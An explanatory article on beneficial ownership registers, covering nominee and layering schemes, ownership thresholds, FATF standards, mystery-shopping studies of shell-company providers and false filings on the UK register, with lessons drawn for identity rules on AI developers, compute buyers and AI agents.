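# What beneficial ownership registers show about evading identity rules for AI

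## Beneficial owners, company registers and identity rules for AI

A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns, controls or profits from a company, whoever's name is on the papers. An ownership register is an official list in which companies must name their beneficial owners. Governments have mostly set up these registers to fight money laundering, corruption and tax evasion, since people with money to hide often hide it in companies. The World Bank note *Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Hartmann, 2024) cites a review of 213 cases of grand corruption, in 70% of which the culprits laundered the proceeds through companies.

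Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence. They want to know who owns or controls a company that trains powerful models, who is really buying the chips, and who is responsible for software that opens accounts and spends money on its own. Company registrars have dealt with people trying to avoid such questions for about ten years, and their experience is the closest available test of how these rules might work for AI.

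### Controlling a company without appearing on its papers

A company can own property, sign contracts and hold a bank account in its own name. Its shareholders own it and vote, its directors run it, and its papers name both. A person named as the holder of shares is their legal owner, but not necessarily their beneficial owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) stresses this distinction, pointing out that the title to a company may belong to someone other than the person who ultimately controls it.

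Suppose a city has barred a businesswoman, Marta Kovac, from bidding for its contracts, but she wants to bid anyway. She pays a corporate service provider, a business that forms companies for clients and often supplies addresses and nominees. The provider forms Alder Ltd, gives it a street address, and finds Paul Reyes to be its only director and shareholder. Alder is now a shell company, meaning that it exists legally but has no staff or real business. Once it bids for a city contract under Marta's direction, it is a front company, one that poses as the real buyer or user on behalf of someone else.

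Paul is a nominee, a real person who lends his name as director or shareholder and follows another's instructions. A firm can also be a nominee. Private papers tie Paul to Marta. One is a power of attorney, which lets her act for the company from behind the scenes. Another may be a resignation letter that Paul has signed but not dated. FATF reports have documented cases of such letters, which would let Marta dismiss Paul at any time and even backdate the dismissal. Providers commonly advertise this kind of service, which FATF calls "signature for sale". A cousin or an employee can also act as a nominee without a written contract, and some people in financial trouble sign for bogus companies in return for payment. Many nominees are innocent, such as a bank that holds shares in its own name for a brokerage client.

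Marta can further hide her ownership of Alder by layering, which means placing several companies or trusts between an asset and its beneficial owner. The provider forms a second company, Birch Holdings, in another country, and Birch takes over Paul's shares in Alder. Then a trustee in a third country takes over the shares in Birch. In a trust, one person, the settlor, hands assets to a trustee, who holds the legal title and manages the assets for the benefit of others. Here the beneficiaries are Marta's children, and the trustee does as Marta suggests. An investigator who looks up Alder now finds Birch, and one who looks up Birch finds the trustee if Birch's country keeps a register and lets foreigners consult it. Otherwise the investigator must ask a foreign authority for help and wait.

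FATF gives the example of a company in one country that was formed by a provider in a second, with a nominee director from a third and a corporate owner from a fourth. Such structures escape national supervision, sometimes by design. If Marta chose her countries because they had the weakest requirements, she was also jurisdiction shopping.

### The identity check and the control check

An official might want to verify two different things about Paul. An identity check confirms that a named person exists and is the one presenting the documents, while a control check confirms that the person really owns or directs the company, account or system. FATF calls these "verification of identity" and "verification of status".

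Paul passes the identity check because his passport is genuine, the face in it is his, and the electoral roll confirms his address. If he then falsely declares himself the owner of Alder, the register gains an entry that names the wrong owner, even though his identity has been verified. Identity checks work well against forged or stolen identities. Against a willing stand-in, their only use is to record the name of someone an investigator could later question.

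The scheme ought to fail at the control check. FATF suggests asking whether the named person holds ownership, voting or control rights that fit the definition, whether he exercises them in his own name or on the instructions of an undisclosed third party, and whether he is a plausible owner given the company's structure and risk profile. Paul meets the first test as long as the shares are in his name. On the third, a registrar might well wonder how a man with no money and no history in construction came to own a firm that bids for road contracts, but implausibility is only a hint. The answer to the second question decides the matter, and the evidence for it is in Marta's drawer or, if the nominee is a cousin, doesn't exist.

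FATF describes the search for undisclosed nominees as investigative work, which it expects of the police or regulated professionals more than of registry clerks. For informal nominees, it puts more weight on punishing false declarations than on preventing them, and it says that verification does not imply "a zero-failure approach".

Identity is also easier to check than control. A person's identity hardly changes over a lifetime, and a computer can compare it with a passport database in seconds. Control can change with a phone call, so somebody has to repeat the check, and no government keeps a database of who takes orders from whom. Understandably, states begin with the identity check. In the United Kingdom, the legal term for a beneficial owner is a person with significant control (PSC). In its notice *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026),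 the company registrar, Companies House, says that a PSC must now prove their identity once, receive a personal code, and attach the code to each role they hold. The service compares the person's details with the entry on the register. The procedure it describes has no step for testing whether that person controls the company.

FATF's advice could allow this. It recommends stronger checks where the risk is higher, but it lets a country verify only identity for a very small company whose legal owner, director and beneficial owner are the same person. If Marta uses only one company and coaches Paul to say that it is his, the company will appear to qualify for this lighter check.

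### Thresholds, and two ways of calculating a stake

Most laws set a minimum stake for counting as a beneficial owner, and FATF allows countries to set it anywhere up to 25%. In the UK, a shareholder must have more than 25% of the shares or votes to count as a person with significant control (PSC). The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the threshold at 25% or more. If four people each own a quarter of a company, their shareholdings alone would make them all beneficial owners under the EU rule, but not PSCs in the UK.

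Five associates with 20% each leave nobody above 25% under either rule. Each of *n* equal shareholders owns 1/*n* of the company, so they all stay below a threshold *t* when *n* is greater than 1/*t*. It takes six equal shareholders to stay below 20% and seven to stay below 15%. Lowering the threshold to either level would therefore require the evader to find only one or two more associates, while honest companies would have more names to report. The EU regulation lets the European Commission set a lower threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for riskier categories of company. The Commission must report by July 2030 on whether a general cut below 25% is necessary and proportionate.

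If no one's stake crosses the ownership threshold and no one else is found to control the company, FATF calls for recording its senior manager instead, but cautions that this does not make the manager a beneficial owner. In a company like Alder, that manager would be Paul.

The percentage is only one test, however. UK law has five, and a person who meets any of them is a PSC:

- more than 25% of the shares;
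- more than 25% of the votes;
- the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
- "significant influence or control" over the company by any other route;
- significant influence or control over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other tests.

The government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) gives examples of the last two. A founder who has sold nearly all their shares still counts if the remaining shareholders always or almost always vote as the founder recommends. An outsider who regularly directs a significant part of the board also counts, and a settlor whose instructions the trustees generally follow may count. The EU regulation similarly treats a majority of the votes as control even when several people acting in concert share it, and lists family relationships and nominee arrangements among the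 possible means of control.

Under rules like these, Marta is a beneficial owner of Alder even though she holds no shares. If five associates agree to vote as one of them directs, that person is a beneficial owner too. The law covers both cases, but officials may not learn of them. A shareholding leaves a document that an official can read, whereas an understanding between friends comes to light only if one of them declares it or somebody investigates. FATF concedes that informal control is harder to detect and will in practice matter less to the routine collection of information.

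When ownership is layered, a person's stake depends on how it is calculated. Suppose there is no trust, Marta owns 60% of Birch, Birch owns 40% of Alder, and unconnected people own the rest of both companies. Multiplying the two stakes gives Marta 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24% of Alder, which is just under the threshold. The other method is based on control. Marta controls Birch because she has 60% of its votes, so she decides how it votes all its shares in Alder, and the law credits her with the full 40%.

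UK law takes the second route. Under *References to people with significant control over a company*, a schedule to the Companies Act 2006, anyone with a "majority stake" in a company indirectly holds whatever that company holds, and the rule applies down a chain as long as each company has a majority stake in the next. German practice, according to a note by the law firm Deloitte Legal, also rules out multiplying stakes from different levels. The EU regulation does multiply stakes, and adds together the results from separate chains. But under an extra provision for structures that mix ownership with control, a person who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the target is also a beneficial owner, and this includes Marta at 24%.

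Neither method is simply the stricter one, as the figures for a few structures show.

| Marta's share of Birch | Birch's share of Alder | Her stake by multiplication | Her stake if only control of Birch counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| 45% | 80% | 36% | none |
| 45% | 40% | 18% | none |

Multiplying stakes is least reliable for long chains of companies. If Marta owned 70% of a company that owned 70% of a second, which owned 70% of a third, which owned 70% of Alder, her stake would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, although she could outvote everyone at every level. The control method misses the large minority holder in the table's second row, unless Marta dominates Birch in some other way. A well-advised person would choose the arrangement in the third row, which stays below the threshold under either method and under the EU's combined rule, and would have reliable friends hold the rest.

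### The international standard and the spread of registers

FATF issued the first international standard on beneficial ownership in 2003. It is now Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal persons, while Recommendation 25 covers trusts. FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in March 2022, after inspections of its members rated only 9% of countries effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the worst result on any of its measures. Countries must now ensure that a public body holds beneficial ownership information in a registry, or have an alternative that is just as quick to consult. They must also require companies to keep the information themselves, and must use other sources where the risk calls for it. The information has to be adequate, accurate and up to date. Countries may choose between disclosure, licensing and a ban for nominees.

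Registers were already spreading by then. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a 2015 EU directive required member states to create central registers; the UK's opened in 2016, and the United States later built one but has since largely withdrawn it. Hartmann reports that the number of countries with a registration law rose from 34 in 2018 to 97 in 2022. More than 120 have promised a register, but fewer than half of those had a working one when Hartmann wrote.

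### Whom the AI rules address

Identity rules for AI, some in force and many still proposed, address three groups. The first is developers, especially frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive models, as each law defines them. Regulators want to know which people own or control these companies, and New York has enacted an ownership disclosure requirement of this kind. The second group is buyers of compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models) and of access to the models themselves. Regulators want to know who will really use what the customer buys, and usually leave it to the seller to find out, under a "know your customer" (KYC) duty to establish who the customer is before and while doing business with them. The third and newest group is deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as buying things or opening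 accounts, with little supervision. Regulators want to know which person or company set the agent to work and is responsible for what it does.

FATF's definition of a beneficial owner has a part that fits each of these. It covers the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, which fits a developer with shareholders and a board. It also covers the person "on whose behalf a transaction is being conducted", which fits a front company that orders chips or an agent that rents a server. The ownership thresholds and multiplied stakes carry over only to developers, because nobody holds a percentage stake in a login. Checking who controls an account or an agent means finding out whose instructions it is carrying out, which Paul's passport could not show.

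## Test purchases of anonymous companies from thousands of sellers

FATF's standard requires businesses that form companies to do KYC checks, so the provider that formed Alder for Marta Kovac should have found out who she was before selling her anything. Anyone can test whether providers comply by writing to ask for a company. For *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), the political scientist J. C. Sharman wrote to 54 providers in 22 countries in 2007 and 2008. His emails, sent under his own name, described a consultancy project that called for confidentiality and low taxes.

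Of the 54 providers, 45 offered him a company, and 17 of these asked for no proof of identity, only a credit card and an address for the paperwork. Those 17 included all four American providers and nine of the 13 that replied from other rich countries, but only four of the 28 that replied from offshore centres. He also bought a few companies. One of them, André Pascal Enterprises, was a British company with a nominee director and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificate. It cost £515.95, the forms took him 45 minutes, and his name did not appear in the share registry.

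Bank accounts were harder to get. When Sharman asked the 17 lax providers for an account to go with the company, 12 of them demanded notarised documents. A company without an account can still own a building or sit in the middle of a chain of other companies.

### Seven thousand emails from 21 invented consultants

The test of 54 providers showed that anonymous companies are for sale, but it was too small to show how the results depend on the customer and the country. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, so repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to limit liability, pay less tax and keep the business confidential, and asked which identity documents the provider would need. Because most countries had no official list of providers, the researchers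 built their own from Google searches.

They randomly assigned versions of the email to providers, as in a drug trial, so any difference in replies too large to be chance must come from the wording. In the placebo version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The "corruption" customer came from a country like Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. One such customer wanted confidentiality "in case of any complications down the road". The "terrorism" customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept a low-risk customer but mentioned FATF's identification rule, added a warning about penalties, named the US tax authority (the IRS) as the enforcer, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

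Two people coded every reply. A provider complied fully if it asked for a notarised or otherwise certified copy of a photo identity document, and partly if it asked for identification but did not require certification. The researchers ran a separate experiment on 1,722 American providers.

| Version of the email | Emails | No ID asked | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply | No ID, as share of replies |
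|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | | | | |
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% | 16% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% | 19% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 13% |
| FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% | 17% |
| FATF rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% | 15% |
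| Extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 12% |
| **US sample** | | | | | | | |
| Placebo | 829 | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% | 43% |
| Corruption | 533 | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 78.2% | 47% |
| Terrorism | 557 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% | 35% |
| FATF rule | 549 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 11.3% | 76.0% | 42% |
| Tax authority (IRS) | 553 | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% | 38% |

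The last column is calculated from the published counts, and the other percentages are shares of all emails. The American rows add up to slightly less than 100% because the published outcomes account for a few emails fewer than the totals.

### "Nearly half" of the replies

The study's best-known result is that in 48% of the replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Most emails got no reply. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tabulation of 7,146 approaches, of which 4,365 went unanswered, 747 were refused and 616 produced an offer with no identity check. Those 616 offers are 22% of the replies, under 9% of the emails and 30% of the cases in which a provider was willing to sell.

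The 9% is the most relevant figure for someone seeking an anonymous company, because it takes unanswered emails into account. The 30% is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how providers treat the customers they accept. The 48% is the loosest measure, as it includes providers that asked for an uncertified scan of a passport. Such a scan is easier to fake than a certified copy, but it would give an investigator a lead.

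Most of the providers that never replied were not reacting to risk, so their silence doesn't show that the rules work much better than the replies suggest. Findley and colleagues tested this by writing to them again under a new alias, asking only whether the firm was still in business and helping customers. About nine in ten ignored this email too. Suspicion does seem to explain some of the silence. In the international sample, 45% of providers ignored the placebo customer and 58% ignored the terrorism customer. Because the emails were assigned at random, the 13-point difference is probably due to providers that were put off by the risk.

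Unanswered emails also make anonymous companies look harder to get in the United States than they are. American providers left 77% of emails unanswered, but 41.5% of those that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only ten replies in the whole American experiment asked for certified documents.

### Risky customers and reminders of the law

FATF expects sellers to look harder at riskier customers. In the experiment, the customer's apparent risk had much more effect on whether providers replied than on how they checked identity. Among providers that replied, 34% demanded certified documents from the placebo customer, 33% from the corruption customer and 37% from the terrorism customer. Findley and colleagues report that the corruption email reduced compliance. It did as a share of emails sent, but almost entirely because fewer providers replied.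 A consultant on government procurement from a notoriously corrupt country did not face more questions than a consultant from Norway, but should have. One provider offered the terrorism customer anonymity "for an extra $25".

Offering extra money had a modest effect. Demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%, but offers to sell a company without any identity check did not rise. The bribe seems to have persuaded some providers to accept an uncertified scan instead.

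Telling providers about FATF's rule made no significant difference in either sample, and neither did warning them about FATF penalties. Mentioning the IRS significantly cut offers without identification, from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%, perhaps because American firms know that the IRS can punish them and may never have heard of FATF. But demands for certified documents stayed at 0.4% and more providers didn't reply, so fear of the IRS made them avoid the customer rather than check his identity.

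Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, looked more closely at reminders of the law, using 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The dates and numbers suggest they drew largely on the same emails, so their study is better read as a further analysis than as a second test. They kept only customers from low-risk countries and added a version that appealed to the provider's sense of what reputable businesspeople do. Across the whole sample, no version raised the share of firms demanding certified documents.

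In tax havens, the warning about penalties cut that share from 40% to 24%, while the share of providers that didn't reply rose from 35% to 45%. The appeal to good conduct led more providers there to answer, and refusals rose from 6% to 14%, possibly because a customer who praises the rules and then asks to get round them sounds insincere.

A follow-up survey found that about 70% of firms did not know the international standard, so a reminder could have informed many of them. But the reminder in the experiment came from a customer who plainly hoped to avoid the rule. The experiment cannot rule out that a letter from a regulator with the power to inspect would have worked better.

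### Whether an emailed offer amounts to a sale

None of the emails in *Global Shell Games* led to a purchase. Once a provider said which documents it wanted, the researchers thanked it and wrote that their needs had been met. The study would exaggerate how easy it is to buy an anonymous company if salespeople described lax requirements by email but still asked for a passport before taking an order.

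Allred and colleagues reply that Sharman had already followed 45 providers to the final step in his earlier audit, and completed purchases in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. No provider changed its requirements during the process. Providers also told the researchers in interviews that mixed messages about paperwork would hurt business, because they want the documents quickly to close the sale.

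This answer is reasonable, though it rests on few cases. Only 17 of the 45 had waived the check, so only those could have gone back on a waiver. None did, but the true rate of reversal could still be as high as 16% (at the 95% confidence level). If 16% of the 616 lax offers had fallen through, the success rate would drop from 8.6% of emails to about 7.2%, which changes little.

The choice of providers probably biases the results the other way. Police can also find the firms that turn up in a Google search, and Allred and colleagues suspect that harder-to-find firms are more likely to break the rules. A criminal who is introduced to such firms may therefore find it easier to buy an anonymous company than the researchers did.

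### Banks, and a second round of emails

The same three researchers then turned to banks, this time using real companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes how they set up 12 companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for them. One of the researchers was the beneficial owner, and the staff who wrote the emails used their own names. The companies came from places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. The emails also varied the stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million. The $30 million was the owner's actual income from research grants.

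Before the experiment, the researchers sent a neutral enquiry, which about 75% of the banks and 60% of the intermediaries ignored. They also described the design to 116 scholars of international political economy, who predicted that banks would react strongly to risk.

In the published version, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Banks were also no more receptive to richer customers, which counts against the idea that they were accepting risk in return for profit. The researchers suggest that banks follow set routines for new customers. That fits the earlier results, in which providers also either did not answer or sent much the same list of requirements to everyone.

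According to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the terrorism signal led to fewer replies and more refusals. Companies from the two tax havens got as many replies as others but faced weaker checks. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative, such as Paul Reyes, could have sent his own passport. These results come from early correspondence, however, and a bank can check a customer again before and after it opens an account.

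A further round of test purchases examined stand-ins like Paul. In *Signatures for Sale*, Nielson and Sharman (2022) drew on thousands of requests for shell companies and called nominee arrangements "a major but underappreciated point of vulnerability". A provider that copies the nominee's passport would count as compliant in *Global Shell Games*. The compliance rates in these studies therefore measure whether providers check a customer's identity, not whether they check who controls the company.

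In 2020 and 2021, Findley and colleagues repeated the original experiment with about 5,400 approaches. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers warn against reading much into these differences, because they had searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed since the first experiment. Still, they found no visible improvement after a decade of new ownership laws.

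This test would not detect the spread of ownership registers, since the researchers recorded only what the seller demanded. The second round is also not independent of the first, because Sharman took part in both. He had also worked on an earlier World Bank study, *The Puppet Masters* (2011), which used mystery shopping too, according to a fact sheet by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (2021).

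### Tax havens, rich countries and the regulation of sellers

Findley and colleagues calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count" for each country, the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company with no identity check. The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. They found no lax provider in the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas, Jersey or the Seychelles. American incorporation services did worse than providers in any other country except Kenya.

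Tax havens performed well on every measure. Allred and colleagues found that about 37% of emails to tax havens led to a demand for certified documents, against roughly 14% in the rich countries of the OECD and 10% in developing countries. The comparison between rich and developing countries is less clear, because providers in rich countries were more likely both to sell with no identification and to insist on certified documents.

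One explanation is regulation. Nearly all offshore centres regulated their providers when Sharman did his audit, whereas Britain and the United States did not. Findley and colleagues report that several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records of asking for identification. Zimmerman likewise concludes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a policy brief on the experiment, that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the sellers. Audits need not cost much. Nielson told BYU News, in *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds*, that an inspector only has to check whether the documents are on file.

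A country's laws are a poor guide to what providers do. FATF's inspectors grade countries on their rules, and Allred and colleagues found that the grade for beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in providers' behaviour. The grades for two related rules on checking customers explained practically none. Findley and colleagues compared a broader index of financial laws with the first round of emails and found that the index accounted for 17% of the differences between jurisdictions (*r*² = 0.17), which they call relatively strong. The United States was much laxer in practice than its laws would suggest.

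Supervision with inspections probably raises compliance, but the evidence comes from comparing countries that differ in other ways too. Tax havens depend on foreign customers and have reason to fear being put on an international blacklist, so their providers might be careful even without inspections. No government has assigned inspections at random. The closest thing to an experiment is the IRS email, which made providers warier but did not get them to check identities. This matters in the UK, which now lets authorised agents verify identities for its company register.

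### Trying many sellers

A compliance rate of 90% offers little protection if a customer can go to the next seller. Suppose a share *p* of sellers waive the check and the customer picks sellers independently. The chance that all of *n* sellers turn the customer down is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10% and 20 tries, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The average number of tries needed is 1/*p*, which is the Dodgy Shopping Count.

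| Sellers that waive the check | Average tries needed | Chance of success in 20 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% (rich countries) | 7.8 | 94% | 22 |
| 10% | 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 4% (tax havens) | 25.2 | 56% | 74 |
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 299 |

Halving the share of lax sellers only doubles the average number of emails a customer has to send, and an email takes minutes to write. Even if only 1% of sellers were lax, a patient customer would eventually find one. Real customers can also start with the places that have the worst reputations instead of choosing at random. Allred and colleagues put the average number of attempts at about four, but their count of lax sellers included those that would accept an uncertified scan.

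The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but they may not be. If every seller in a country follows the same strict rule, 20 tries there are no better than one, and the customer has to look abroad. The chance of success also depends on how many firms sell compute at a large scale. If there are only four, each with a 10% chance of being lax, a customer who tries them all has a 34% chance of finding a lax one.

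A shared blacklist can end the search early. If each try has a chance *p* of success and a chance *d* of getting the customer reported to every other seller, the chance of succeeding before being reported approaches *p*/(*p* + *d*) as the number of sellers grows. When *p* and *d* are both 10%, this chance is about 30% with four sellers and never exceeds 50%. In the email experiments, *d* was close to zero because the researchers could keep writing to other providers even after a few threatened to call the police.

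Cost deters only those who cannot pay. If each attempt costs *c* and a fraction *p* of sellers are lax, a buyer would spend *c*/*p* on average to get a company. With a non-refundable application fee of $2,000 and one lax seller in ten, that would be $20,000, enough to put off a petty fraudster but not someone moving millions.

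## False filings on the UK company register, 2016 to 2025

A customer could form a British company directly through Companies House, the state registrar, instead of finding a lax private provider. According to the campaign group Global Witness, Companies House handled about 40% of incorporations this way and was not covered by the law that made private providers check their customers. The fee in 2018 was £12. From 2016 companies had to name their beneficial owners, but for nearly eight years Companies House did little to check the answers. The register from those years shows how people fill in an ownership form when the law requires true answers but hardly anyone checks them.

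### What companies had to file

From 30 June 2016, companies had to send ownership details to the registrar. For each person with significant control (PSC), a company had to give a name, date of birth, nationality, country of residence, home address and correspondence address, and say which legal tests the person met. The public could see everything except the home address and the day of birth. A company could instead name another company as its controller, if that company kept its own PSC register or had its shares on an approved stock exchange. A company could also state that it had no PSC, or that it was still looking for one.

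None of these answers required evidence. The registrar had to accept every filing that was "duly made", as the National Law Review's *In Clear Sight* (2022) puts it. The policy had a long history, and the UK government's *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform White Paper*, which proposed to end it, opens by quoting advice "not to throw the slightest obstacle in the way of limited companies being formed", since an obstacle would stop ninety-nine good companies for every bad one.

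Anyone who knowingly or recklessly filed false information risked a fine and up to two years in prison, but in practice prosecutors pursued companies that filed nothing. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019) counts 65 directors and 77 companies convicted by March 2019 of failing to report their PSCs, with typical fines of £300 to £500. It lists no convictions for naming a false PSC.

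The review puts compliance at 99.3% in December 2018, but it counted any filing as compliance. Marta Kovac's company would have counted as compliant whether its filing named her, Paul Reyes or nobody. Companies House at first had only six people policing the register of about four million companies, and 20 by January 2018.

### Patterns in the open data

The government let anyone download the whole register for free. For *The Companies We Keep* (2018), Global Witness and volunteers from the charity DataKind UK combined it with other data and searched the resulting ten million-plus company records for signs of evasion. They found that 87% of companies, almost 3.6 million, named at least one person with significant control (PSC). They repeated the analysis a year later for Global Witness' *UK Government's no questions asked approach to companies*.

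| Pattern | Companies, March 2018 | Companies, 2019 | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it has no PSC | 335,010 | 336,224 | No shareholder has more than 25% |
| Names a foreign company from a country without an approved stock exchange | 10,150 | 8,872 | The filer misread the rule |
| Has a PSC who controls more than 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 | A formation agent's unsold stock |
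| Belongs to a circle of companies that control one another | 328 | 487 | The filer entered the wrong company |

Many of the "no PSC" statements must be true, but their concentration at some addresses is suspicious. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% of companies made this statement, compared with 99% at some of those addresses. Another 46,042 companies named an owner that led, through one or more other companies, to a company with no PSC.

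Naming an ineligible foreign company hides the owner just as well. Of the foreign companies in the table's second row, 72% had a link to a secrecy jurisdiction, a place whose laws keep ownership information from outsiders, so a reader who followed the entry would usually reach a foreign registry that discloses little or nothing. In a circle of companies, A names B as its controller and B names A, so the reader never reaches a human being.

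Only 31 people appeared as the PSC of more than 100 companies, whereas over 800 people were directors of that many. Global Witness takes this as a sign that the register had forced companies with nominee directors to disclose more about who controlled them. The true number of such PSCs may be higher, because the register gave people no unique number and the same person often used different addresses for different companies. Not all 31 were nominees. One ran a company formation business and controlled 997 companies, most of them dormant and probably held for sale.

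Some entries gave implausible birth dates. In January 2018 the register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two and one with a birth date in the future, according to Global Witness' *In pursuit of hidden owners behind UK companies*. An earlier analysis, described in Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register*, found 2,160 owners with a birth year of 2016 and others with birth years as late as 9988.

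### Telling mistakes from avoidance and fraud

A false or useless entry can result from a mistake, avoidance or fraud. In a mistake, the filer misreads the form or mistypes an answer. In avoidance, the owners arrange their shares so that a truthful filing names nobody. In fraud, the filer knowingly gives a false answer.

The infant owners were probably nearly all mistakes. Someone who enters the current year as the year of birth registers the owner as a baby by accident, and a criminal inventing an owner has no reason to choose that age. Companies House responded by adding a prompt for anyone who entered an age below 16 or above 100.

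A statement that a company has no PSC can be any of the three. Five associates with 20% each can make it truthfully if none of them directs the others. In 2017, a property company owned by Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, and his wife made this statement although each of them held more than 25%. Hunt's spokesman blamed an accountant's error. At a business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 registered companies made the same statement, and 761 of those had a director with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion. Hunt's entry on the register looked the same as those of these 761 companies. The only grounds for suspicion were the number of companies and the director's convictions, which were known from outside the register, and even these do not prove that the statements were false.

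Asking companies about doubtful entries is an inexpensive way to help separate mistakes from evasion. In early 2018 Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies whose named corporate owner might not qualify. Over 70% changed their entries, 5% confirmed that they were correct, and Companies House was still pursuing the other 25% when the government reviewed the register. The high response suggests that most of these companies had misunderstood a complicated rule. But a changed entry may still be false, because an evader who gets such a letter can name a nominee.

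The Ukrainian lender PrivatBank alleged that its former owners had taken $1.7 billion from it through fraudulent loans, which they denied. Most of the money reportedly went to three UK companies. In 2017 all three stated that they had reason to believe they had no person with significant control (PSC). In early 2018 two of them named a man with an address in the city where the bank has its headquarters. The new entries looked more complete, but nobody had checked whether he controlled the companies.

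The data can prove that some entries are wrong, such as a circle of owners or an unborn shareholder, but not why. They are least useful for detecting plausible lies. If Alder Ltd had named Paul as its PSC, it would have been one of the 3.6 million companies that appeared to be in order. The 335,010 "no PSC" statements set an upper limit on how many companies used that answer to hide an owner, but there is no comparable limit for companies that named the wrong person.

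Carelessness adds to the difficulty. In a survey of 500 companies for the government's review, a third of those that said how many PSCs they had gave a different number from the register. Some respondents may have misremembered, or their companies may have changed hands, but few people who had filed false information deliberately would contradict it in a survey.

### The prosecution of Kevin Brewer

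In March 2018 the government announced the conviction of Kevin Brewer, a businessman, which it believed to be the first for falsifying company information (press release reproduced in Tax Research UK, *Companies House is a national disgrace*, 2018). Brewer had complained that Companies House formed a third of all new companies without checking anyone's identity (Bartholomew's Notes, *Man Prosecuted After Showing How Easy It Is To Create Bogus UK Companies*, 2018).

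To make his point, Brewer formed John Vincent Cable Services Ltd in 2013 and listed Vince Cable, then Business Secretary, as a director and shareholder without Cable's knowledge. He then wrote to Cable to tell him. Companies House dissolved the company. In 2016 Brewer formed Cleverly Clogs Ltd in the names of James Cleverly MP, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, then the minister responsible for Companies House, and an invented Israeli.

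Brewer pleaded guilty. The court fined him £1,602 and ordered him to pay more than £10,400 in costs (Stubley, 2018, *Companies House lambasted for trumpeting conviction of fraud whistleblower Kevin Brewer*, The Independent). Brewer said that those concerned had ignored him when he asked to discuss the problem. Companies House replied that it had warned him after the first company and that he had then formed a second.

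That is a fair reason to prosecute Brewer, but it doesn't justify leaving others alone. One company had a director whose name was Italian for "the chicken thief" and whose stated occupation was fraudster. Another gave an address that translated as "Street of the 40 Thieves". The business department confirmed in October 2017 that it had taken no action against the people responsible. In July 2018 Brewer was still the only person prosecuted for a false filing, according to Global Witness. A prosecutor has to show that the filer knew the information was false or didn't care, and Brewer had said in writing that he knew. A longer maximum sentence would hardly have deterred anyone who kept quiet, because they were so unlikely to be detected.

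### Five companies with invented accounts

False filings can also make a worthless company look rich. On 31 July 2025 the High Court in Manchester wound up five companies that had reported huge sales but had no genuine business, according to the Insolvency Service's *Five companies shut down for filing false and forged accounts*. The companies claimed to be supermarkets, car dealerships and other businesses. They shared a director or shareholder and used the same office addresses in Croydon and elsewhere in South London.

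Four of them reported the following figures for 2022. The margins are calculated from the reported turnover and profit.

| Company | Turnover | Profit | Profit margin | Assets before | Assets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automarket Europe | £327m | £198m | 61% | £629,220 | £84m |
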